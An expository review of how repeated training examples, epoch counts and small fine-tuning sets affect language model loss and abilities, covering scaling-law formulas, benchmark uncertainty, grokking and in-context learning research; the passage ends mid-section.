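# How repeated examples and small fine-tuning sets change what language models can do

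## What is being counted: examples, passes and updates

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) given the text so far. Training changes the network's parameters in small steps called gradient updates, and each update makes the tokens of some training examples a little more probable. Anyone training a model must decide how many different examples to gather and how many times to go through them. The standard advice is to gather as many examples as possible and repeat them as little as possible.

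Three findings complicate that advice. First, for the same total amount of training, a model can learn a task from a small set of examples repeated many times, but learn it more slowly or not at all from a large set of fresh examples. Second, a pretrained model fine-tuned on about a thousand examples can match one fine-tuned on many thousands. Third, both effects depend on the setting, and in other settings the same choices do nothing or do harm.

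### Counting the training

In *Emergent Properties with Repeated Examples*, Charton and Kempe (2024) define the data budget as the number of distinct training examples. They define the training budget as the total number of examples processed during training, including repeats. An epoch, or pass, is one complete run through the training set, so ten passes over a million distinct examples make a data budget of one million and a training budget of ten million. Other researchers call the training budget the compute budget. Charton and Kempe's term distinguishes it from the amount of computation, which also depends on the size of the model.

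The update budget is the total number of gradient updates. Most training runs make one update per batch of examples, so the update budget is usually far smaller than the training budget. At 64 examples per batch, for instance, 600 million examples come to about 9.4 million updates. With one example per batch the two budgets are equal, and the update budget is the number of passes times the number of distinct examples. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) count updates this way in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, with a maximum of 51,200. That budget allows one pass over 51,200 examples, 16 passes over 3,200, or 128 passes over 400. All three make the same number of updates, and if the smaller sets are random draws from the largest, they also process about the same amount of text. They then differ only in the variety of examples and the cost of the data.

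Training with fewer updates does not always take less compute, because larger batches reduce the number of updates but increase the compute each one needs. Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Less Data, Faster Training*, therefore define training compute for a given model as the number of updates times the batch size, which is the same as the training budget. They use the term "small-vs-large gap" for cases where a model reaches a target performance with less compute by repeating a smaller dataset than by using a larger one.

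### Stages of training and what the losses measure

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training. The model learns to predict text from a huge corpus, mostly gathered from the internet. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions or finish a long argument.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the base model further to imitate example answers. Each example pairs a prompt x with an answer y made up of tokens y₁ to y_T, and training lowers the loss

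L = −Σ log p(y_t | x, y₁ … y_{t−1}),

which adds up, over the tokens of the answer, how improbable the model found each one given everything before it. A token to which the model gave probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss; one at 0.99 adds 0.01. For mathematics and science the answer is often a long chain of thought, a worked solution of up to thousands of tokens written out before the final answer. People are slow and expensive writers of such solutions, so developers commonly take them from another, usually stronger, model. Training on another model's outputs is called distillation.

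Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs no worked solutions. The model writes its own answers to a problem, an automatic check accepts or rejects each one (for instance, by comparing the final number with the known result), and training makes the accepted answers more probable. Each example in RLVR is a problem, and the model writes new answers to it on every pass, so the training text changes even when the problem is repeated.

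The training loss is the loss on the examples used for training. Developers also hold some examples back and compute the validation loss on those, to see whether improvement carries over to new cases. Charton and Kempe say a model overfits when its validation loss starts to rise while its training loss keeps falling. Memorisation means that the model can reproduce its training examples nearly token for token. Kopiczko and colleagues track it by token accuracy, the share of answer tokens in the training set that match the model's most probable next token.

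A benchmark score measures whether the model's own argument ends in the correct answer, which neither loss does. Validation loss on worked solutions measures how much probability the model assigns to someone else's wording of an argument, so it can, at least in principle, rise while the benchmark score improves.

### Why fresh examples ought to win

The case against repetition draws on statistical learning theory, the branch of mathematics that studies when rules inferred from examples hold for new ones. In the standard setting, as von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008) describe it in *Statistical Learning Theory*, each example is drawn independently from a fixed but unknown probability distribution. A classifier's risk is its average loss over that distribution. Because the distribution is unknown, researchers can compute only the average loss on the examples they have. The classifier generalises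 well if that average is close to the risk.

Independence between examples brings the error rate on a sample close to the true rate. For a classifier chosen in advance, the error rate on n independent examples typically differs from the true rate by an amount proportional to 1/√n. But the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) points out that a classifier chosen in advance is useless, and that training instead picks one after looking at the data, usually from infinitely many candidates, one of which may fit the sample by luck. Theorists therefore look for bounds on the gap that depend on both the richness of the set of candidates and the number of examples. These bounds typically tighten as the number of examples grows.

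In such a bound, n is the number of independent draws, so repeating the same examples does not increase it. Sixteen passes over 3,200 examples leave n at 3,200. If the bound shrinks as 1/√n, it is four times as wide for 3,200 examples as for 51,200 fresh ones, and more than eleven times as wide for 400 examples as for 51,200. Repetition also gives the model more opportunity to memorise, which many researchers have thought harms generalisation.

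The argument bounds the error a learner may make after training on a given number of samples, but not the number of updates it needs to find a good rule. A network can have enough data in the statistical sense and still be far from a solution when its updates run out, and more fresh data will not obviously help. Liu and colleagues make a related point about earlier theory on repeated passes, which shows that T updates on a small, reused sample can do as well as T updates on fresh examples. Reuse in this case saves samples. Reaching the same error in fewer than T updates, which would save compute, is a separate claim that needs a different explanation.

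Theorists who did study compute had some reason to expect that more data would reduce the amount needed. *More data speeds up training time in learning halfspaces over sparse vectors* (Daniely and Linial, 2013) studies a classification problem in n dimensions that can be learned from a number of examples proportional to n if computing time does not matter. Under a widely believed hardness assumption, no efficient algorithm can succeed with so few examples. An efficient algorithm does exist when the number of examples is roughly proportional to n². The proof does not extend to neural networks trained by gradient updates.

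A larger training set is not guaranteed to improve generalisation for every learner. Loog and Viering (2022), in *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior*, collect cases in which it does not, and remark that this surprises many people in the field. Charton and Kempe argue that theory supports using large training sets, but that the practice of never repeating an example rests more on belief. That practice is also fairly recent. By their count, the first GPT model was trained for 100 passes over its data, BERT for 40 and GPT-2 for 20, while recent models are trained on most of their pretraining data only once.

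### The benchmarks, and how far to trust a score

Much of the evidence from fine-tuning comes from scores on three tests. AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a school competition with 30 problems a year, split into two papers of 15. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so guesses are rarely correct. MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems from the larger MATH collection. GPQA consists of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, with four options each, so random guessing scores 25% on average.

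Models answer with some randomness, and researchers often let them try each problem several times. Average accuracy is the share of correct answers across all n attempts at each problem. Pass@n is the share of problems that the model solves in at least one of n attempts. The two measures can differ widely. Suppose one model always solves the same 10 of 30 problems and never solves the other 20, while another solves each problem one time in three. Both have an average accuracy of 33%, but pass@16 is 33% for the first and nearly 100% for the second. Pass@n needs care on multiple-choice questions, because four blind guesses at a GPQA question include the right answer 68% of the time.

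Two other things can change a model's score without changing its mathematical skill. A model that reaches the length limit before giving a final answer gets no credit, so researchers also report the termination rate, the share of answers that end before the limit. AIME problems also become public soon after the competition, so a model's training data may include them or their solutions. This is called contamination, and it means the score partly reflects recall.

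Then there is plain chance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions of a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger pool and gives the standard error of a score p on n questions as

√(p(1 − p)/n).

For a model that gets half of 30 problems right in a single run, the standard error is √(0.25/30), or 9.1 percentage points. The usual 95% interval, plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, runs from 32% to 68%. If we treat two such models as independent, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 13 points, so it would have to exceed 25 points to be distinguishable from chance. On MATH-500, a model that gets half the problems right has a standard error of 2.2 points.

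More attempts per problem reduce the error from random variation in a model's answers, but not the error from which 30 problems the examiners chose. In Miller's worked example, where success rates on the problems are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, random variation in the answers accounts for two thirds of the variance. Sixteen attempts per problem would then cut the standard error from 9.1 points to 5.6, and no number of attempts could bring it below 5.3. Comparing two models problem by problem removes some of the remaining error, because a problem that is hard for one tends to be hard for the other. If difficulty for the two models correlates at 0.5, Miller's formulas give a standard error of about 6 points for the difference, so a gap of less than 12 points on one year's AIME could still be luck.

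Measured variation is at least as large as these calculations suggest. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs. The smallest tests varied most. For comparison, Miller's example implies about 7.5 points on 30 problems from chance variation in the answers alone. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least ten runs. They also found that hardware affected scores, with one model's result on AIME 2024 varying by up to 8 points across five computing clusters.

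Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show by simulation that intervals from this formula are usually too narrow on tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval instead. The problem is clearest for weak models. For 3 right answers out of 30, the standard interval runs from −0.7% to 20.7%, which includes impossible negative scores, while the Wilson interval runs from 3.5% to 25.6%. All these intervals cover only the uncertainty from testing one finished model. A second model trained on a different random subset of the same data would score differently, and measuring the difference would require more training runs.

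### Elicitation and learning something new

When fine-tuning raises a score, it may have taught the model something, or it may have made the model use an ability it already had, which is called elicitation. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) defines the difference in terms of "accessible support", the set of behaviours that a model can practically produce within a finite budget of sampling and search. Training that makes behaviours inside this set more likely is elicitation, and training that enlarges the set creates a capability. The definition needs the word "practically" because a language model gives some tiny probability to almost any string of tokens, so in a strict sense every base model can already write every proof.

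Reinforcement learning shows how large an effect elicitation can have. Many versions reward correct answers and penalize drift from the base model, with strength β. In the ideal solution, each answer's probability is its probability under the base model multiplied by exp(R/β), where R is the reward, then rescaled so the probabilities sum to one. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and β = 0.2, the multiplier for correct answers is e⁵, or about 148. A base model that was right 1% of the time becomes right 60% of the time after training, which would look like a new skill on any chart of average accuracy. But if the base model was right one time in a million, the trained model still fails more than 99.9% of the time.

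Li and Liu argue that the name of a training method does not show whether the model gained a new ability or drew on one it already had. SFT on a stronger model's solutions may teach the student something it could never have produced, and reinforcement learning under a tight penalty may only reshuffle what was already there. Scores do not show this either. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) observe in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that a model with a hidden ability and a model without it can score the same before fine-tuning, and that both can improve as examples are added.

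Pass@n on the base model is a partial test of whether an ability was already there, since a model that shows the ability within a reasonable number of attempts evidently had it. But someone has to choose that number, and a solution that the base model finds once in a thousand tries has less than a 2% chance of appearing in 16. Donoway and colleagues propose measuring information instead. They add up the loss on each example when training first reaches it, subtract the loss the finished model would have on the same number of new examples, and treat the difference as the amount of generalisable information the parameters have taken in. Teaching a new ability should require a lot of this information, whereas a hidden ability may surface after very little data. However, the measure depends on test loss, so it would miss an improvement in final answers if the loss didn't fall.

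## 2019–2026: repetition in pretraining, from a rule against it to measured costs

In 2019 Aran Komatsuzaki published *One Epoch Is All You Need*, and most later developers of large language models followed the rule in its title. The rule had little downside as long as fresh text was plentiful.

A single pass over a web corpus still repeats text, because the web holds many copies of the same pages. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021), Katherine Lee and colleagues argued for removing them. Removing exact and near copies made training more efficient and reduced how much training text models reproduced word for word, according to the summary by Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026). It is less clear whether deduplication also makes models more capable. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023),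 Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues note that the 2021 paper measured perplexity, the loss on another scale, and not performance on tasks. When they tested models of 4.2 billion parameters on 19 language tasks, deduplication did not help.

### A small part of the text, repeated many times

The strongest early evidence against repetition came from Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*. They trained transformer language models on 100 billion tokens each. In the main series, 90 billion tokens came from text that appeared once, and the other 10 billion came from repeating a much smaller random sample of the same corpus. A sample of 1 billion tokens needs 10 passes to fill that share, and a sample of 100 million, which is only 0.1% of the training budget, needs 100.

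With that pool, an 800-million-parameter model ended up with about the test loss of a model half its size. At the worst point, its loss was nearly as high as that of a 340-million-parameter model. The repeats did much more harm than leaving out that tenth of the training would have done. Repeating a larger pool fewer times or a smaller pool more times did less damage.

When 90% of the tokens came from the repeated pool, the test loss of some models fell, rose in the middle of training and then fell again, a pattern called double descent. With 50% repeated tokens, the rise flattened into a long plateau. The damage peaked where the training loss on the repeated pool approached zero, meaning the model had nearly memorised the pool.

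Hernandez and colleagues use a rough calculation to explain why memorising a small pool could do so much damage. Their 800-million-parameter model has a loss of about 2.0 per token on ordinary text, a 400-million-parameter model has about 2.2, and perfectly memorised text has a loss of 0. Suppose memorising the pool used up half the larger model's capacity. Its average training loss would then be 0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98, slightly below the 2.0 it would have without memorising the pool. Because training reduces average loss, it can lead the model to memorise the pool even though the model gets worse at everything else. If the pool is large and repeated only a few times, the model can't memorise it. If the pool is tiny, memorising it takes up little capacity. The damage should therefore be greatest in between, as it was. The calculation doesn't show that memorising 100 million tokens really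 takes half the model's capacity.

Repeated data harmed some abilities, including copying, far more than the average loss suggested. The researchers tested copying by giving models the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter* 11 times in a row and measuring the loss. When 3% of the training tokens were repeated data, at the most harmful number of passes, several models copied as badly as models a third of their size, although their general test loss matched that of models at most 15% smaller. When "Potters" came up again in the text, a very small one-layer model trained on repeated data gave "ters" less than 4% probability after "Pot", while a control model trained on unique text gave it more than 97%.

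Transformers do much of this copying with induction heads. An attention head is a component that passes information from earlier tokens to the current one. An induction head works with a second head to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of whatever followed it there. The researchers scored how well the heads matched such earlier occurrences. With 3% repeated tokens, the score fell on average to that of a model 32% smaller, again a larger effect than on general test loss. They suggest that memorisation had displaced the circuits for copying. They tried to trace this inside a two-layer model but found no clear evidence on whether the induction heads had weakened or other heads were interfering with them.

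Fine-tuning undid part of the damage. Models pretrained on 90% repeated tokens, with the repeats shown the number of times that did the most harm, forgot the repeated text fairly quickly during fine-tuning on Python code. They still ended up worse than models trained on the code from scratch.

### The same damage in units of compute

Hernandez and colleagues trained every model on 100 billion tokens, so their small models saw far more tokens per parameter than their large ones. They extrapolated that as few as two passes would seriously harm models with hundreds of billions of parameters, but they predicted this only for models also trained on 100 billion tokens.

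Chudnovsky and colleagues repeated the experiment but trained larger models on more tokens. Their standard run used 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio commonly used to get the lowest loss from a given amount of compute, and other runs used from a quarter to four times as many. They trained models of six sizes, from 34 million to 344 million parameters, on deduplicated educational web pages. A pool of repeated documents again supplied 10% of the tokens, and they varied the number of passes over it from one to as many as 20,000.

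The loss again peaked at an intermediate number of passes. For the smallest model the worst case was about 1,400 passes over a pool of 50,000 tokens, and for the largest it was about 155 passes over 4.5 million tokens. At the peak, the loss was 1.0 to 4.2% above that of a run without repeats. That looks minor until one asks how much compute it would take to produce the same loss without repetition. The researchers fitted a curve to their six standard runs without repeats,

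L(C) = 2.365 + 6.647 × 10⁵ · C^(−0.317),

where C is training compute, and read off the compute at which a clean run would have the loss of the repeated one. For the 344-million-parameter model the answer was 67% of the compute actually spent. The curve is so flat at that point that a third less compute raises the loss by under 3%. For the smallest model the equivalent waste was 19%.

These percentages are less certain than the shape of the curve. The fit has three free constants and six data points, each setting had a single training run, and the largest model trained at only one length. The trend in the worst number of passes can't continue indefinitely, because the fitted formula would give an impossible value of about 0.9 for a model of 70 billion parameters.

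The researchers also found the same peak in ordinary linear regression, which has no attention heads to damage. In their model, the learner can use only some of the features that determine the outcome, so the rest act as noise. Noise from different examples tends to cancel out, but the r copies of a repeated example all carry the same noise, so its contribution to the variance grows with r² while the example's weight in the data grows only with r. This pulls the estimate towards the noise in the repeated examples. In simulations, the error was largest when the repeated set was influential but too big for the learner to fit harmlessly. This makes the peak look like a general effect of duplicated samples on a learner of limited capacity, though it doesn't explain why copying ability suffers most.

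### What several passes over the whole corpus are worth

A developer who runs out of text has to repeat the whole corpus, not a small pool inside a stream of fresh text. Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 models to study this case, with 10 million to 9 billion parameters and up to 1,500 epochs. They started from the Chinchilla scaling law, published in 2022, which predicts a model's loss from its number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

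L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the loss that would remain however large the model and dataset were. The second term is the loss added by too small a model, and the third is the loss added by too little text. The remaining letters are fitted constants.

The law assumes that each token appears once. For repeated text, the researchers replaced D with a smaller quantity D′, the effective data, which is the amount of fresh text that would be worth as much. (They discounted surplus parameters in a similar way.) They assumed that each pass extracts a fixed fraction of whatever a token still has to teach, so each pass is worth a little less than the one before. Adding up the passes gives approximately

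D′ = U + U · R\* · (1 − e^(−R/R\*)),

where U is the number of distinct tokens and R the number of passes after the first. The constant R\* came out at 15.4, which means that each pass is worth about 6% less than the previous one.

For four epochs, R is 3 and 1 − e^(−3/15.4) is 0.177. Multiplying by 15.4 and adding the first pass gives D′ = 3.73U, so four passes over a corpus are worth nearly as much as one pass over four times as much text. Because β is about 0.35, the data term of the loss is only 2.5% higher than it would be if all the text were fresh. The measurements fit this well. A model of 8.7 billion parameters trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens had a final loss only 0.5% higher than one trained for one epoch on 178 billion.

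For 40 epochs, R is 39 and D′ is 15.2U. The 39 repeat passes together add as much as about 14U of new data, and the last one adds only 8% of what the same amount of new data would. D′ stays below 16.4U however many passes are made.

The figure for 40 epochs is probably too generous. In this formula, extra repeats can stop lowering the loss but can never raise it, and the researchers excluded from their fit most of the runs in which extra epochs did raise it. They report that the formula badly underestimated the loss of models trained for 44 epochs, whose loss had begun to rise midway through training. They expected better regularisation (techniques that limit overfitting) to prevent such rises.

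### Better than stopping, worse than fresh text

Repeated text can be less useful than fresh text and still be better than no further training. In Muennighoff and colleagues' experiments with 100 million distinct tokens, models of 146 million parameters reached their lowest loss after 59 passes, or 5.9 billion tokens in total. By the formula, this training was equivalent to only 1.6 billion fresh tokens. Training on 5.9 billion fresh tokens would therefore have been better, but when only the 100 million were available, stopping earlier would have left the loss higher.

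Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured both things directly. They trained models of 23 million to 361 million parameters for up to 16 epochs and compared each repeated run with two others of the same model size. One comparison run made a single pass over the same distinct text, which shows what stopping would have cost. The other made a single pass over as much fresh text as the repeated run had processed in total. They define the value of a repeated token as

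η = (U_eq − U)/(D − U),

where D is the total number of tokens processed, repeats included, and U_eq is the amount of fresh text that gives the same loss in one pass. If repeats are as good as fresh text, η is 1, and if they add nothing, it is 0.

A token in the second epoch was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a fresh one. After that, its value depended on the number of training tokens per parameter (D/N). At 300 tokens per parameter, repeats were still worth about 0.65 on average after eight epochs, while at five their average value had fallen to zero or less. The average fell to one half at about 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24 epochs, which is between five and six epochs at 20 tokens per parameter and between ten and eleven at 300. The "four epochs" figure from 2023 therefore varies with this ratio. In a separate set of runs, models trained for four epochs on 1 billion distinct tokens. Repeated tokens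 were worth an average of 0.81 for a model with 59 million parameters and 0.59 for one with 1 billion, so the four epochs were equivalent to 3.4 billion and 2.8 billion fresh tokens. Both are below the 3.73 billion that the older formula predicts.

Of the repeated runs that could be compared with a single-pass run on the same distinct text, about a quarter ended with a higher loss. The extra compute had made those models worse than if training had stopped after one pass.

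No effective-data formula with a value between 0 and 1 can describe such runs. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, therefore count repeated tokens as if they were fresh and add a separate penalty for overfitting. The simplest version of the penalty is

P · R · N/U,

where P is a fitted constant. It grows with the number of repeats and with the size of the model relative to its distinct text. In their data, which cover models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters and up to 16 epochs, each extra pass did more damage than the last. This one-constant version also fitted the published runs of Muennighoff and colleagues better than their own formula did. Chai and Xiong arrived at nearly the same variable: the extra loss compared with fresh text grew almost in proportion to R · N/U.

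The penalty changes the recommended balance between model size and number of epochs. With 500 million distinct tokens and a fixed compute budget, the predicted optimum is a model of 700 million parameters trained for ten epochs under the Chinchilla law, 950 million for seven under the 2023 formula, and 2.2 billion for three under Lovelace and colleagues' law. Lovelace and colleagues trained all three and got perplexities of 20.4, 19.3 and 17.7, where lower is better. Chai and Xiong, using a different corpus and training recipe, predict that for the same amount of distinct text, a model of only 164 million parameters reaches the lowest possible loss after about five epochs. The two teams agree that extra passes eventually do harm, but they disagree widely about how large a model a given corpus can support.

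### How the training recipe changes the limit

Part of the disagreement may come from settings that developers chose for single-pass training. One such setting is weight decay, a form of regularisation that shrinks the parameters a little at every update. Lovelace and colleagues found that raising it to ten times the standard value cut the overfitting constant P by about 70%. Chudnovsky and colleagues used a tenth of the standard value, so stronger regularisation might remove some of the damage they measured.

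Batch size also matters. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, Min (2026) asked how low the loss can go when distinct text is limited to 1 billion tokens and compute is unlimited. Min tuned the learning rate, weight decay and number of epochs for each batch size. Validation loss was lowest with batches of 64 sequences, smaller than the 512 to 2,048 usual for models of the sizes tested. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, reducing the batch size from 512 to 64 lowered the loss from 3.124 to 2.977 and raised the number of epochs at which validation loss was lowest from 8 to 20. For a model with 153 million parameters, that number of epochs rose from 40 to 112.

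One pass over 1 billion tokens takes about 480 updates with batches of 512 and about 3,800 with batches of 64, so the best small-batch run of the larger model made about 20 times as many updates as the best large-batch run. Late in training, the large-batch model had lower training loss but still had higher validation loss, a sign of overfitting, so a shortage of updates doesn't explain the result. Min's explanation is that gradients computed from few examples are noisy, and the noise makes it harder to fit chance patterns in a small corpus. With batches of 16, the additional updates outweighed this benefit and the model overfitted again.

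The arrangement of the repeats also affects the loss. When the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with large batches on the same sequences in the same order on every pass, its best loss was 3.205. Shuffling the sequences between passes reduced it to 3.124, and cutting the documents into new sequences each time reduced it to 3.064. Chai and Xiong found that timing had a larger effect. With the same text and number of passes, replaying one portion of the corpus several times before moving on to the next raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte of text.

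All of Min's gains are relative to stopping instead of making another pass. Twenty useful passes over the same text still help less than the same amount of fresh text would, and they take time. Min extrapolates that a model with 70 billion parameters and 10 trillion distinct tokens could need more than 20 years of training to get close to its best loss, because small batches leave less work to split among processors.

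### Repeating only the scarce text

Developers have more web pages than they need and too little of the specialised text they want most. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, studied this case with mathematics, code, Wikipedia and medical text, one at a time. The distinct specialised text amounted to a fortieth, a twentieth or a tenth of the training budget. They repeated it one to seven times and filled the rest of the budget with fresh web text. Each additional pass over the mathematics, for example, therefore replaced the same number of tokens from new web pages.

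Loss on held-out mathematics was lowest after about five passes through the mathematics text. The other three kinds of text reached their minimum earlier. The best number of passes had almost no correlation with the amount of distinct text (0.02), but it was higher for kinds of text on which a model could reach a lower loss (a correlation of −0.94). With only four kinds of text, the second correlation mostly reflects differences between those kinds. A possible reason for it, based on the paper's theoretical model, is that each pass teaches more of the regularities in the text but also fits more of its noise, so repetition becomes harmful sooner when the text is noisier.

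Chai and Xiong report the apparent opposite, that more predictable text degrades faster when repeated. They trained on each source separately, without mixing in a large supply of other text, and measured the degradation against fresh text. Both results could therefore be right, but predictability is not yet a reliable guide to how often to repeat a text.

The effect of model size also depends on whether the corpus grows with the model. If the corpus stays the same, the best number of passes falls as models get larger. In Chai and Xiong's runs, it fell from about 15 for a model of 127 million parameters to 4 for one of 2 billion. If the training text grows in proportion to the model, this trend disappears, and Li and colleagues found that the best number of passes rose slightly with size. The expression R · N/U accounts for most of this difference, since each repeat does more harm when N grows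 and U does not, but about the same harm when they grow together.

### Validation loss and abilities

Nearly all of these results are measurements of loss on held-out text. Hernandez and colleagues list the lack of tests on downstream tasks as a limitation, and note that overfitting doesn't always make a model worse at such tasks. Muennighoff and colleagues tested abilities and found no significant difference in the average score over 19 tasks for up to about four epochs, followed by a decline. Lovelace and colleagues also used 19 tasks, but reported bits per byte, which measures the probability a model gives to a task's text, not how often it answers correctly.

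An average over all tokens can hide a change in one skill. Suppose a skill matters for one token in a thousand, and learning it reduces the loss on those tokens from 2 to 0. The average loss then falls by only 0.002. When the loss is around 2, the 0.5% difference that Muennighoff and colleagues call negligible is about five times as large. In the copying test, for example, models that had lost much of their ability to copy looked only slightly worse on general text. Skills can also appear without much effect on an average. When Muennighoff and colleagues replaced part of the natural-language text with Python code, the average score over the 19 tasks hardly changed until code made up more than half of the data, but scores on a reasoning task and a text-generation task rose sharply as soon as the data included any code.

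The measured harm from repetition is therefore worse prediction of text of the same general kind as the training data. These measurements would not detect a skill that a model learns only when its examples repeat, and small transformers trained on arithmetic have learned such skills.

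## 2022–2025: how the mix and frequency of examples decide what a network learns

Researchers study when an ability appears by training small networks on artificial data and controlling how often each example, task or fact comes up. In several cases, networks learned an ability from one mix of examples but almost none of it from another mix with the same amount of training.

### Grokking: a rule learned long after the examples

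In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer to fill in arithmetic tables. One table gives x/y modulo 97, where numbers wrap round to 0 after 96. The researchers represented each number as an arbitrary symbol, so the network could learn about the numbers only from the equations. They trained it on a random fraction of the table and tested it on the rest.

A network trained on half of the division table reached nearly perfect training accuracy within 1,000 updates. Its accuracy on the other half stayed close to chance for about 100,000 updates and took nearly a million to catch up. The researchers called this late generalisation grokking. The table has 9,312 equations, so at their usual batch size of 512, one pass over half of them takes about nine updates, and a million updates come to about 110,000 passes.

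The delay depended on how much of the table the network saw. For a table that combines rearrangements of five objects, as the share used for training was cut from 30% to 25%, each percentage point removed added 40 to 50% to the median training time, which compounds to a five- to eightfold increase. With larger shares, accuracy on the held-out equations followed training accuracy more closely. Weight decay more than halved the number of examples needed compared with most other changes to the training. For some formulas, the network never generalised, even from 95% of the table.

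Grokking shows that a network can learn a rule after it has memorised its training examples, which weakens one common objection to repetition. It does not show that a small dataset is better than a large one. Many passes made up for the missing equations, but the network would have learned the rule faster with more equations.

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, attribute the delay to two mechanisms, or circuits, that form in the same network: one memorises the training answers, and the other computes answers by a general rule. The general circuit develops more slowly but can give equally confident answers with smaller parameters. Because weight decay penalises large parameters, training can reduce the total penalty by strengthening the general circuit and weakening the memorising one.

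Memorising takes larger weights with each additional example, while the size needed for the rule stays the same. Varma and colleagues inferred that below some critical dataset size, memorising takes smaller weights than the rule, and they tested this on addition modulo 113. They trained networks on the full table until they were perfect, then continued training on only part of it, so the networks saw no new examples. When that part was small enough, accuracy on the rest of the table fell to nearly zero. As they had predicted, the drop was sharp and came at the same dataset size whatever the strength of weight decay. They also trained 200 new networks on 1,500 to 2,050 of the 12,769 equations, slightly more than the estimated critical size. At least six clearly got stuck at intermediate accuracy, which suggests that a network can contain both a memorising circuit and one that uses the rule.

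This explains the late switch to a rule and the need for a minimum number of examples, but only part of the delay. Varma and colleagues don't know why the general circuit develops more slowly, or why the delay grows so steeply as the dataset shrinks. Grokking also occurs without weight decay, as it did in the million-update run, and they can only suggest that gradient descent itself has a similar effect. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, offer an explanation based on the overall size of the parameters. Large parameters can fit the training data well, but test loss is low only within a narrower range of sizes, which the network may take a long time to reach. They used this idea to produce grokking on images, language and molecules, and to eliminate it on arithmetic. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found grokking even in linear regression,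 so an explanation specific to neural networks can't cover every case.

Sudden learning can also happen when no example repeats. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained a small transformer on new addition problems at every update. The loss stayed flat, then fell quickly. During the plateau, the attention layer was slowly learning which inputs to combine. Starting with the right attention weights removed the plateau, but starting with the right weights in other layers did not. Repetitive output and nearly identical internal representations of different tokens, both signs of such a plateau, also occur early in the pretraining of the open language model families Pythia and OLMo. Theorists later asked whether repeated examples can speed up this learning of attention.

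### In-context learning: common items, rare items and distinct tasks

Language models can learn a task from a few examples in the prompt, without any change to their parameters. This is called in-context learning. *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022) tested which properties of the training data produce it.

Researchers trained a transformer on drawings of 1,623 handwritten characters. Each training sequence showed eight drawings with their labels, then a ninth drawing for the network to label. Every character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could store the labels in its parameters. When the ninth character had appeared earlier in the sequence, the network could also copy its label from there. The researchers tested copying with new characters given random labels, and storage with familiar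 characters that did not appear earlier in the sequence.

In-context learning appeared only when the training data contained many different characters and many of its sequences were "bursty", meaning that the character to label had already come up several times in the same sequence. With 90% of sequences bursty, in-context learning improved but memory for the labels got worse as the number of characters rose from 100 to 1,600 and each became rarer. Recurrent networks, an older design, never beat chance at in-context learning on the same data.

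When all characters were equally common, no network was good at both. Chan and colleagues then made the frequency of each character proportional to 1/k^α, where k is its rank from most to least common. At α = 1, which is roughly the pattern of word frequencies in natural languages, the network learned new characters from context and also remembered the labels of the ten most common ones, but it never learned the labels of the rare ones. With the 12,800 characters used, including rotated and mirrored versions, the ten most common supply about 29% of the drawings at α = 1, compared with 0.08% if all are equally common. The data thus combined a few items repeated very often with many seen rarely. Two-set training later created this combination on purpose for arithmetic.

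In-context learning can fade with further training. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks for up to 50 million updates, 100 times as many as in the earlier work. The ability appeared, then faded while the training loss kept falling. All the sequences were bursty, so the networks could have solved the task by copying labels from context, but they gradually came to rely on labels stored in their weights.

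The composition of the data affected how long in-context learning lasted. Singh and colleagues compared two datasets of 256,000 drawings, one with 12,800 characters drawn 20 times each and the other with 1,600 characters drawn 160 times each. In-context learning reached a higher level and declined more slowly in networks trained on more characters. A penalty on large parameters stopped the decline for as long as training ran, but those networks stored few or no labels.

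Singh and colleagues' evidence suggests that the two ways of solving the task compete for space in the network. Wider networks kept more of their in-context learning, and it also lasted longer when the researchers penalised only the layers thought to store facts. This partly explains why the ability fades, but not why it appears at all if training eventually favours stored labels. The researchers did not test large language models, but they suggest that the ability may last longer there because natural language contains so many rare words.

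In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) varied the number of distinct tasks while keeping the total at 128 million training sequences. Each task was a linear equation with eight coefficients. A sequence gave up to 16 noisy examples of inputs and outputs from one equation, and the transformer had to predict each output from the examples before it. The inputs and noise were new every time, but the equations came from a fixed set.

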